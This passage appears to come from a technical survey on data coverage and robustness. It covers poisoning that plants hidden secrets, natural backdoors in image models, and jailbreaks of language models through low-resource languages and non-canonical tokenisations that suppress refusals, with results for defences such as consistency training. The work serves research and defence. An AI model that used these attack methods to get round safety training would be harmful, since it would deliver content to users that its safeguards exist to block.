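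That number measures certainty and can't be compared with an attack success rate. It shows that the model learned the secret, though the model doesn't always output a token that ranks in its top 20. Putting the secrets directly into the training data worked better, but the indirect poison did transfer between model sizes. Poison made with the 1.4-billion-parameter model worked better on the smallest model than poison made with a model of that smallest size.

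The attack assumes that the attacker knows the tokeniser, and a standard quality filter rated every poisoned text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also didn't test whether a secret survives post-training. Even so, their experiment means that a search of the training data for a known trigger or response can find nothing even when the data planted both.

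## Evaluations on inputs the training data barely covers

The attacks in the last two sections all require some influence over the training data, but a model can also have weaknesses that come only from how its developers sampled the data. In malware detection, for example, researchers have measured how far detectors' scores fall when a realistic sample replaces a convenient one.

### Training on old malware and testing on new

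*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested two well-known detectors of malicious Android apps. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid is a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) that uses patterns in how an app's functions call one another. The test data contained 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malicious, which is within the 6% to 18.8% range estimated for Android apps in general.

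Researchers often test malware detectors by cross-validation. They divide the apps at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split usually puts relatives of each test sample in the training set. In real use, a detector has to recognise families that appeared after its training ended. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore also trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

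Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps, testing on those from 2015 to 2018. They replaced MaMaDroid with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught).

| Study | Detector | Random split | Trained on 2014, tested on later years |
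|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The later apps are a new target distribution in the sense of the domain adaptation bound, so a good score on the old apps guarantees little about the score on the later ones. Some of the fall may come from the amount of training data, since a random split also gives the detector more apps to train on. But when Pendlebury and colleagues tested the detectors on malware older than their training data, the scores were 0.76 and 0.49, well above those for newer malware, presumably because the later training data still contained relatives of the old families.

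The proportion of malware in the test set can hide the problem. If malware makes up a share $\pi$ of the test set, and the detector catches a share $r$ of it while raising false alarms on a share $f$ of harmless apps, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless apps. Its precision is 64% when a tenth of the apps are malicious and 99% when nine-tenths are, and its F1 score rises from 0.71 to 0.89 although the detector is the same. Pendlebury and colleagues found that with 90% malware in both training and testing, Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 even on later apps. From those figures alone, a reader would conclude that the detectors' performance hardly declined over time.

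Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a realistic test. All training samples must predate all test samples, malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. Breaking the second rule has unpredictable effects, because the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. Breaking it raised Drebin's score from 0.58 to 0.77 in the original study but lowered it from 0.47 to 0.30 in the extended one.

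Even the corrected scores may be too high, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that antivirus programs disagreed on, roughly 13% of the collection they sampled from. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, regard removing uncertain cases from a test set as a form of sampling bias.

### Samples from different places and the shortcuts they create

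Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of them. They then measured the effect of where apps come from. In AndroZoo, the collection that both versions of *TESSERACT* used, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus programs flag come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this difference will probably end up with harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from Chinese stores.

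To measure how the source of malware affects detection scores, Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, adding 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. The detector Drebin had a recall of 96.4% with the Chinese-store malware and 84.6% with the Google Play malware, so the share of malware it missed more than quadrupled. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. For a second detector, Opseqs, recall fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. These experiments deliberately ignored the dates of the apps, so all the scores are probably too high.

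Each detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, so the drops in score show how much the mixed origins had inflated the results. They don't show how well a detector trained on Chinese malware would detect malware from Google Play. It would probably do worse than 84.6%, because its training data would have included no Google Play malware.

The mixed-origin dataset also gave Drebin a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label only because of how someone collected the data. One of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless was the web address of the Google Play store. Bayes' rule shows how a sample can create such a feature $f$:

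$$\frac{\Pr[\text{harmless}\mid f]}{\Pr[\text{malicious}\mid f]}=\frac{\Pr[f\mid\text{harmless}]}{\Pr[f\mid\text{malicious}]}\cdot\frac{\Pr[\text{harmless}]}{\Pr[\text{malicious}]}$$

Suppose 60% of the apps in one store contain the address, compared with 2% of apps elsewhere. If all the harmless apps come from that store and all the malware comes from elsewhere, finding the address multiplies the odds that an app is harmless by 30. If both come from the same store, the factor is close to 1 and the address provides almost no evidence. Such a shortcut behaves somewhat like a backdoor trigger that nobody planted. An attacker could exploit it by adding the feature to a malicious input, though Arp and colleagues didn't test this.

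VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code, also relied on artefacts in its data. The dataset had 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them labelled as vulnerable, and some memory buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class. A simple linear classifier did better on the same dataset.

### Image triggers that nobody planted

In photographs, a shortcut could be an object that often appears beside another. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched the large image collections ImageNet and Open Images for objects that could serve as triggers. They treated each collection as a network in which two objects are linked if they appear in the same photographs, and picked objects with many strong links. For the classes, they chose a set that often appeared with the trigger object but seldom with each other. Everyday things such as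 clothing and furniture met the requirements, with at least 200 photographs of each class without the trigger and at least 50 with it.

Models trained on ten-class datasets from Open Images assigned 68% of test photographs containing the trigger object to the target class. They classified 72% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 79% for models without the backdoor. When the researchers skipped the step that keeps the classes from overlapping, these figures fell to 63% and 58%.

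The trigger objects occurred naturally alongside other objects in the photographs, but Wenger and colleagues changed the labels of the photographs containing the trigger, which made up 20% of the training data. Models without the backdoor never assigned such photographs to the target class. An object that appears with many classes makes a poor shortcut, because it doesn't predict any one of them until someone changes the labels. The study shows that an attacker who can alter labels may find suitable trigger photographs in a public dataset, but not that the original datasets had given models these backdoors.

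Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, come closer to showing that. They downloaded 56 normally trained models, 40 of them for images, and searched each for fixed alterations that would make the model assign many different inputs to one class. They found 315 of these natural backdoors, at least one in every model. In an ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to the chosen class. Across 20 models trained on CIFAR-10, the best patches succeeded 88% of the time on average, where chance would give 10%. Some other types of alteration worked less well, such as warping the image, which succeeded 31.5% of the time.

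Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause. They made triggers using three CIFAR-10 models and tested them on models with different designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the weakest worked on about half of the test images. Since the models shared a dataset but not a design, they had probably learned the same superficial features from the data.

This evidence is indirect, because the experiment didn't remove the suspected features from the data and retrain. Tao and colleagues also found their triggers with a search program rather than by looking for accidental co-occurrences. The program used access to the models and about 100 images to optimise each trigger, much as an ordinary evasion attack does. Some patches may exploit real shortcuts, while others may work because they look unlike anything in the training images, as the large trigger value did in the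 two-dimensional example.

### Robustness gaps between classes and between groups of people

A model can also be easier to attack on some kinds of input than on others, even if it is equally accurate on all of them. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measure this by the distance $d(x)$ from an input to the nearest point at which the model changes its answer. For a group $P$, they calculate

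$$I_P(\tau)=\frac{\text{members of } P \text{ classified correctly with } d(x)>\tau}{\text{members of } P}$$

which is the share of the group that stays correctly classified when an attacker can make changes no larger than $\tau$. In their illustration, a classifier makes no mistakes on either of two groups, but an attacker with a given budget can change its answer for 70% of one group and only 30% of the other.

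Error rates can differ widely between classes even when each class has the same number of training images, as in CIFAR-10. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports results for a CIFAR-10 model that had undergone adversarial training, the standard way to make a model robust. The model misclassified 82.4% of attacked cat images but only 34.3% of attacked car images, with an average error rate of 56.4%. Without an attack, the error rates were 32.8% for cats and 6.1% for cars.

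Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that much the same classes were weak regardless of the network's design or training settings. They suspect that a class is weak when it resembles another, as cats resemble dogs. Rose and colleagues found something similar for poisoning, where a group's size was a poor predictor of how hard it was to attack.

More recent models have the same weak spot. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 22 models trained for robustness, using a score based on how far the model's confidence in the right class exceeds its confidence in the next most likely one. The score gives a guaranteed minimum for how much an attacker must alter an image to change the model's prediction. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and cars had the highest in ten. Models with better overall scores also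 tended to have wider gaps between classes. This may be partly arithmetic, since classes can't differ much if all their scores are close to zero.

*Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that imbalanced training data reduced both accuracy and robustness, and that accuracy was easier to recover than robustness. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that existing methods raise average robustness mainly by protecting the common classes. Adversarial training could leave rare classes less robust than ordinary training did. Rare classes were more robust after adversarial training on a balanced dataset than on the full imbalanced one, which suggests that their small share of the data was part of the problem.

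The evidence on whether a group's size affects its robustness is weaker for groups of people. Nanda and colleagues tested models that estimate age from faces in the UTKFace dataset. In every model, photographs of people labelled black and of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust than average, while those of people labelled Asian and of children up to 15 were more robust. The results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 varied from model to model. They conclude that both the data and the model contribute to these differences, but they didn't test whether larger groups were more robust.

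Outsiders can seldom make that comparison for commercial systems, whose training data are usually secret. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, added natural kinds of noise to photographs and ran them through services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Errors were more common for people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine. Scarce training data might explain the results for older and darker-skinned people, but seems less likely to explain the result for masculine-looking people.

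Everyday changes in appearance can also affect groups unequally. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) measured how often such changes altered age-checking models' decisions. Averaged across models, beard stubble changed the decision for 24% of Indian faces, the highest rate of any racial group, while East Asian faces were consistently among the least affected. Lipstick changed the decision for 10.2% of women and 7.8% of men. These gaps could reflect the training data, how visible a change is on different faces, or how close the people in each group are to the age limit.

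### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers a vast range of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and less varied collection. A language model that refuses harmful requests can therefore have abilities that extend to inputs its safety training didn't cover, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call *mismatched generalisation*. The model answers a harmful request of this kind as it would any other request, because nothing in its training taught it to refuse.

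A simple model shows where the risk is greatest. Let $a$ be the chance that a language model understands a harmful request and is able to answer it, and let $r$ be the chance that it refuses a request it understands. The rate of harmful responses is then

$$h=a(1-r)$$

If both $a$ and $r$ are 0.99, as they might be in English, the rate is 1%. In a language with $a=0.8$ and $r=0.7$, it is 24%. If the model hardly knows the language and $a=0.1$, the rate can't exceed 10% even if the model never refuses. The most dangerous inputs may therefore be those that pretraining covers fairly well but safety training doesn't, rather than the rarest ones.

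In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with attacks that exploited mismatched generalisation and conflicts between a model's safety training and its other goals. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests they evaluated. They couldn't inspect the companies' training data, so their claim that safety training had missed the inputs that worked is an inference. They also warn that the mismatch could be worse in larger models, because a model that acquires more abilities in pretraining needs safety training that covers more kinds of input. But a larger model might also extend what it learns about refusing to more inputs, and results from different languages provide a way to check whether it does.

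### Harmful responses in different languages

Early studies found large safety gaps between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages (those with little available text) raised the success rate against GPT-4 from under 1% to 79%. Another early study found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as those in high-resource languages, even when users weren't trying to get around the safeguards. The gaps extended beyond the rarest languages. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark of ten languages in which all four models tested gave more unsafe responses outside English.

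Translating harmful requests into low-resource languages is now much less effective as an attack on its own. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared English with four low-resource languages on a standard set of harmful requests. Harmful-response rates were generally low, whereas an earlier study using the same set had found a rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili. English had the lowest rate for every model, although the effect of language wasn't statistically significant within any single model. With five languages, English would have the lowest rate in any one model a fifth of the time by chance, so the fact that it was lowest in every model suggests that a small gap remains.

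*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found a small remaining gap. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on 75 machine-translated requests and used a second model to label the responses. Llama gave no unsafe responses in English but some in every other language tested. Most came from a set of 25 requests whose harmfulness depends on context. On that set, the rate of unsafe responses in Yoruba reached 24%.

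That 24% is six responses out of 25, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 45%. If the true rates were equal, the probability of getting none in English and six in Yoruba would be about 0.02, but this calculation ignores that Yoruba had the highest rate of several languages. No Yoruba speaker checked the six responses, and the labelling model may itself be unreliable in Yoruba.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a collection of more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages, some translated and some adapted to local circumstances. Testing leading open models with these prompts exposed weaknesses that English tests had missed, and the adapted prompts revealed failures that the translated ones did not. A developer who tests only with translations of English prompts could therefore underestimate a model's weaknesses in other languages.

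### What can cause a gap between languages

The rate of harmful responses in a language depends on the model's ability and the quality of the translation as well as on safety training, so a higher rate doesn't prove that the model had too little safety training in that language. If $t$ is the chance that a translation preserves the harmful request, the earlier formula becomes $h=t\,a(1-r)$. A test that reports only $h$ can't separate the three factors. With perfect translation, a rate of 9% could come from a model that understands 90% of requests and refuses 90% of those, or from one that understands 9% and refuses none.

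In this formula, bad translation and weak ability both lower the harmful-response rate, so they can hide a lack of safety training. A low rate in a rare language is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards work there. A high rate is harder to explain by incomprehension alone, but translation can also raise the rate if it softens the wording that a model would recognise as a reason to refuse while keeping the rest of the request intact. Labelling errors can move the rate in either direction.

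Some studies have tried to separate these causes. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* counted irrelevant responses separately from harmful and harmless ones. Language clearly affected the proportions of the three, which the study attributes to irrelevant or nonsensical output, a sign of weak ability or bad translation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* checked its translations by keeping only requests where two translation programs broadly agreed. This changed the rate for a language by at most 2.4 percentage points, so obvious translation errors probably weren't the main cause, though two programs can make the same mistake.

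*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed alternatives instead of using free-form answers, because grammatical breakdown in poorly supported languages can distort the results. This comparison measures the model's preferences even if it can't write well in the language. However, a preference for a harmful option doesn't mean that the model could produce a useful harmful answer.

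Evaluations can also examine a model's internal representations. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the internal signal associated with refusal for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the signal found in English. Literal and culturally adapted prompts had very similar representations (cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996). The paper's interpretation is that these similarities suggest the models represent the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. However, the similarities are between two versions of the prompts, not between each language and English, and two prompts that a model understands equally badly might also have similar representations. A test of comprehension is therefore still needed.

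Comparing varieties of one language is cleaner, because a model is less likely to misunderstand them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models almost never refused prompts written with features of a dialect, but refused more often when users said that they were Black. Answers to dialect prompts were also closer to the reference texts than answers to Standard American English prompts, so weak ability doesn't explain the lack of refusals. The study attributes it to safety training that depends too heavily on explicit keywords. Some refusals are unnecessary, so fewer refusals aren't necessarily worse, but the study also found that dialect speakers received content that was less sanitised.

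The programs that judge responses may also have gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that one recent safety classifier is described as covering 17 languages and another 119, but that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. If such a classifier and the model under test both miss harm in the same languages, the evaluation will make the model look safer than it is.

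A training experiment could show how much of the gap comes from sparse safety data. Researchers would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of safety training in one language, then test them on the same requests, with native speakers checking the requests and responses. They would also need harmless requests of similar difficulty to measure ability. Comparing the results with English would still be difficult, because tokenisers split text in many low-resource languages into more pieces, so the model processes a faithful translation as a very different kind of sequence.

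## Experiments that encode the same text in a different way

Retokenisation changes a prompt's tokens without changing its text. An experimenter replaces the canonical tokenisation with a non-canonical one and gives the model the token IDs directly. Both sequences decode to the same bytes, so any systematic difference in the model's answers must come from the segmentation. Translating a prompt changes its words as well as its tokens, so a test across languages can't show which change affected the model.

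Researchers usually report the result as a relative change. If accuracy is $A_c$ with the canonical tokenisation and $A_t$ with another, the relative drop is

$$\frac{A_c-A_t}{A_c}$$

and the model retains a share $A_t/A_c$ of its performance. A fall from 80% to 60% is a relative drop of 25%, or 75% retained.

### How much ability survives in English

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 English benchmarks. They randomly cut the canonical tokens into smaller ones, and also tried splitting all the text into single characters. The table shows the average share of performance the models retained.

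| Model | Random tokenisation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These figures somewhat overstate how much performance the models retain, because guessing still earns points on multiple-choice questions. With random tokenisation, OLMo's score on a set of school science questions fell from 77.0% to 39.6%. OLMo retained 51% of its score, but only 28% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four options. All three models retained more on tasks with free-form answers. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own output is tokenised canonically, so it soon has familiar text to continue from.

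The bound based on total variation distance guarantees nothing for non-canonical sequences, so theory gave no reason to expect models to handle them this well. The models evidently represent many non-canonical sequences much as they do the canonical ones, probably because the fragments also occur in ordinary text.

A different segmentation can even help. Llama's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting program code into single characters raised Llama's accuracy at identifying what the code does from 68.6% to 82.9%. (Resegmenting a text can also repair errors caused by glitch tokens.)

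Chat models seem to acquire this robustness during post-training. The base models of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 produced garbled words when given text split into characters, but they wrote fluently after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways and measured what share of the words it produced were common English words. The share was 79% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7% when they left out the markers that separate an instruction from its answer.

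They propose that models process retokenised text as if it were misspelled. A base model continues in the same style and so produces more apparent misspellings, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently however the instruction is written. Two results from the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B support this. Both models could repeat a retokenised word more than 90% of the time. But when the models had to choose between a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word with unusual tokens, they identified the misspelling only 48% and 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

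### Differences between languages

English makes up a large share of most vocabularies and training sets, so it may be the easiest case. Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests in 27 languages on six tasks, including school mathematics and reading comprehension. They sampled tokenisations uniformly from all the valid ones, using five random seeds. The table gives relative drops averaged over the languages and tasks.

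| Model | Random tokenisation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Ghosh and Jyothi call Qwen the most robust, which is true for single characters, but Gemma lost slightly less with random tokenisation. The same Llama model lost only 12.3% in the English tests, though those used different benchmarks and sampling. Larger models did a little better. On questions about a passage, the relative drop was 14.6% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

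The main comparison leaves out Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokeniser splits text in these languages almost into single characters, which leaves few alternative tokenisations to test, and Llama doesn't officially support these languages. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenisations with Qwen's vocabulary and about $10^{60}$ with Gemma's.

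Excluding these languages makes the comparison between models fairer but leaves out some of the worst results. Ghosh and Jyothi give separate scores for seven of the nine on a set of science questions. From these scores, Gemma's average relative drop works out at 14.1%, compared with 9.9% on the same task in the main 27 languages. Qwen's drop was 9.1% in the seven and 8.5% in the 27, so it was about as large even where Qwen had few alternative encodings.

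Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that models are more sensitive to retokenisation in languages with a higher fragmentation rate. Their regression, however, only compares questions within a language. It tests whether a model is more likely to answer a question incorrectly after retokenisation if the question has more tokens per word, controlling for whether the model answered it correctly with canonical tokens. In English, the coefficient was −1.11 (p = 0.021), so an increase of 0.1 tokens per word is associated with about 10% lower odds of a correct answer. The coefficient was similar in Chinese (−0.97) but much weaker in Italian (−0.15) and Basque (−0.14), the only other languages for which they report one.

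A link found across questions in one language doesn't establish the same link across languages, which also differ in how much training data they have. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they didn't separate these factors. Another of their tests complicates the comparison between languages. When they used the models' internal representations to match sentences with their translations, retokenisation harmed matching most in well-resourced European languages, although Thai was the most sensitive single language.

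Retokenising a text usually increases its number of tokens, which could harm performance by itself. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the science questions with tokenisations close to the canonical length. The English score hardly changed (88.0% to 87.9%), but the Hungarian score fell from 78.9% to 71.1%. Across the 24 languages with results for tokenisations up to 5% longer, the average loss was about 2.8 percentage points. The canonical scores match Qwen's, and Qwen lost 6.5 points with unrestricted random tokenisation. Length therefore can't explain the whole effect, but the comparison doesn't show how much it does explain, because a sequence of nearly canonical length probably also has fewer changed token boundaries.

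They also tried to make Qwen more robust by fine-tuning it on English science questions in many different tokenisations. With 30 versions of each question, average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% for canonical tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% for random ones. Fine-tuning on 30 identical canonical copies instead gave 81.2% and 73.7%, so most of the gain came from extra training on the task. The model was no less sensitive to tokenisation afterwards, as the relative drop in accuracy from canonical to random tokens was 8.5% before fine-tuning and 8.6% after it.

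### The uneven effect of single splits

Averages over random tokenisations can hide a few splits that have large effects. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) measured the effect of splitting just one token in two. They tried all 526 possible splits across twenty sentences and recorded how each changed a base OLMo 2 model's loss (the negative log probability) on a fixed continuation.

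The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, making the continuation about 10% less probable, but 39% of splits made it more probable. The most harmful split cut the word "river" in a sentence about a canyon and raised the loss by 4.02 nats, making the continuation about 56 times less probable. Among the splits that raised the loss, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase. Seven features, including the token's length, its rarity and the position of the cut, were weak predictors of which splits would matter.

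Wolf and colleagues then made up to 20 splits in a row in each of sixteen sentences. The average loss rose for all of them, but at very different rates. Differences between sentences accounted for 43% of the variation, a rise common to all sentences for 36%, and the particular sequence of splits for 21%. In nine sentences, each further split tended to raise the loss more than the one before, and in four it tended to raise it less. A model that does well on randomly tokenised benchmarks may therefore still fail badly on particular prompts.

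### Retokenising the prompt or the answer

An obvious remedy is *stochastic tokenisation*, which varies the tokenisation during training. It began as a way to make machine translation more robust. Wolf and colleagues prove that its effect depends on whether it is applied to the text the model reads or the text it has to predict.

Suppose a random tokeniser picks tokenisation $t$ of text $x$ with probability $q(t\mid x)$. A language model's probability for $t$ is the probability of the text, $P(x)$, summed over all its tokenisations, multiplied by the probability of that tokenisation given the text, $P(t\mid x)$. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the training data gives their first proposition:

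$$\mathbf{E}[-\log P(t)]=\mathbf{E}[-\log P(x)]+\mathbf{E}[H(q(\cdot\mid x))]+\mathbf{E}[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x))]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the tokeniser's choice is. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the difference between the tokeniser's probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they match. Even a perfect model's loss therefore includes the entropy. The word "lowest" had nine tokenisations with the toy vocabulary. If the tokeniser picks one of them at random, a model that predicts the word "lowest" with certainty still has a loss of $\log 9$, or about 2.2 nats, because it can't predict which tokenisation will be used. To reach even that minimum, it must learn to give all nine equal probability.

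The second proposition covers a prompt $Z$ with random tokenisation $t^Z$ and a continuation $X$ that stays canonical, where only the continuation counts towards the loss. The lowest possible loss is then

$$\min\,\mathbf{E}[-\log P(t_c(X)\mid t^Z)]=H(X\mid Z)$$

where $t_c(X)$ is the canonical tokenisation of the continuation. This is the same minimum as in ordinary training. Once the prompt's text is fixed, its segmentation carries no information about what comes next, so all the segmentations have the same correct answer. Ordinary training specifies that answer for only one of them, and training on retokenised prompts fills in the rest.

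Experiments support a distinction between retokenising prompts alone and retokenising answers too. StochasTok, a method by Sims and colleagues, retokenises both. Wolf and colleagues used it to fine-tune OLMo with increasing amounts of splitting. The share of non-canonical tokens in the model's output reached 92% at one setting and was 42% at the setting with the most splitting. When they retokenised only the prompts, the share stayed below 0.1%. Wolf and colleagues also cite an experiment by Steger and colleagues in which stochastic tokenisation during pretraining made a model worse at predicting canonical text.

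However, the propositions describe the best possible model. A real model has limited capacity and training, so learning to handle retokenised prompts may still make it somewhat worse at other tasks.

### The refusal signal

Splitting a harmful request into tokens in certain ways can make a model less likely to refuse it, even though the text stays the same. This is an especially clear case of mismatched generalisation. Wolf and colleagues studied it by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal state of OLMo's chat model at the end of canonically tokenised prompts. One probe separates harmful from harmless requests, and another sorts harmful requests into six topics. The researchers then applied both probes to new harmful prompts in different tokenisations.

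| Tokenisation of the harmful prompts | Recognised as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, with the same number of extra tokens | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Chosen to weaken refusals | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be correct 35% of the time. The chosen segmentations damaged the topic signal no more than random ones did, but they weakened the refusal signal much more. With 63 test prompts, the difference between 60.3% and 31.7% is 18 prompts. The topic probe provides some of the evidence of comprehension that the study of refusal signals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili lacked, although recognising a topic is easier than understanding a request.

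Wolf and colleagues also tested whether the loss of the signal caused the unsafe answers. They took 80 prompts whose segmentation had produced an unsafe answer and added the usual refusal signal to the model's internal state. The model refused 79% of these prompts and gave unsafe answers to 5%. Adding a random signal of the same strength left 92.5% of the answers unsafe. The model's refusal mechanism was therefore intact, but the retokenised prompts had failed to activate it. The added signal also made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts, so it isn't a usable defence.

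### Consistency training and its cost

*Consistency training* teaches a model to behave the same way however its prompt is tokenised. Wolf and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model, give it the canonical prompt and record its behaviour. They then give the model in training the same prompt in eight random tokenisations and penalise any departure from that behaviour. No one has to write correct answers or label prompts as safe. If $d_0$ is the departure on the canonical prompt and $d_{(1)}$ and $d_{(2)}$ are the two largest departures on the others, the loss is

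$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{d_0+d_{(1)}+d_{(2)}}{3}$$

The departure can be in output probabilities or in internal state. The table shows results for OLMo after several kinds of fine-tuning. "Unsafe" is the share of 200 harmful prompts that each model answered unsafely under segmentations chosen to attack that model. The last three columns cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval), with changes in percentage points.

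| Fine-tuning | Unsafe | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Own answers, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| StochasTok, light splitting | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| SFT on retokenised prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
| Consistency of output | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
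| Consistency of internal state | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

Consistency training reduced unsafe answers about as much as ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of prompts, and lowered accuracy less. On this model, its output-based form lowered accuracy about as much as fine-tuning without any retokenisation, so fine-tuning itself may cause much of the loss. The 23.5% refusal rate for SFT comes from one training run, and two other runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%.

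Smaller models lost more capability. Output consistency reduced unsafe answers from 32.0% to 0.5% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 38.5% to 9.5% in a Gemma model with 4 billion, but instruction-following scores fell by more than 20 points in both. Matching only the internal state at the end of the prompt lowered the Gemma model's mathematics score by 54 points. Also matching the internal state throughout the answer did much less damage. General knowledge scores fell by about one point or less in both models, although instruction-following scores still fell by 13 or 14 points.

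The method works only with suitable training prompts. When Wolf and colleagues used harmless prompts alone, unsafe answers fell only to 31.5%. With light splitting of the prompts, the rate was 16.5%. Extra tokenisations also couldn't replace varied prompts. For the small Llama model, the researchers cut the number of different prompts to an eighth and made up the difference with more tokenisations of each. With output consistency, unsafe answers rose from 2.2% to 20.6%. This fits the second proposition, since a new tokenisation of an old prompt adds no information about how to answer a new prompt.

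Protection against one kind of attack didn't always extend to others. Random misspellings made the original OLMo model give unsafe answers to 19.5% of harmful prompts. Output consistency training reduced this to zero, although it had included no misspellings. This supports the idea that models process unusual tokens much as they do spelling mistakes. But the same training made OLMo and Gemma more vulnerable to an attack that adds text to the prompt, raising its success rate against OLMo from 65.5% to 81.6%.

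The absolute rates of unsafe answers are probably overestimates. They come from an automatic classifier, and when a person checked 56 answers from an earlier round that the classifier had labelled unsafe, only 39 complied with the harmful request. With a second classifier, the rates were lower throughout, but every trained model was still safer than the original.

### Text that looks the same but has different characters

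Retokenisation requires control over the token numbers, but anyone who can enter text can change its characters in ways that a reader won't notice. Unicode, the standard behind almost all digital text, assigns a number to every character, and characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a", can have different numbers. These look-alikes are called *homoglyphs*. Other characters are invisible. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes two further kinds of hidden change, which use control characters to reverse the display order or delete neighbouring characters from view.

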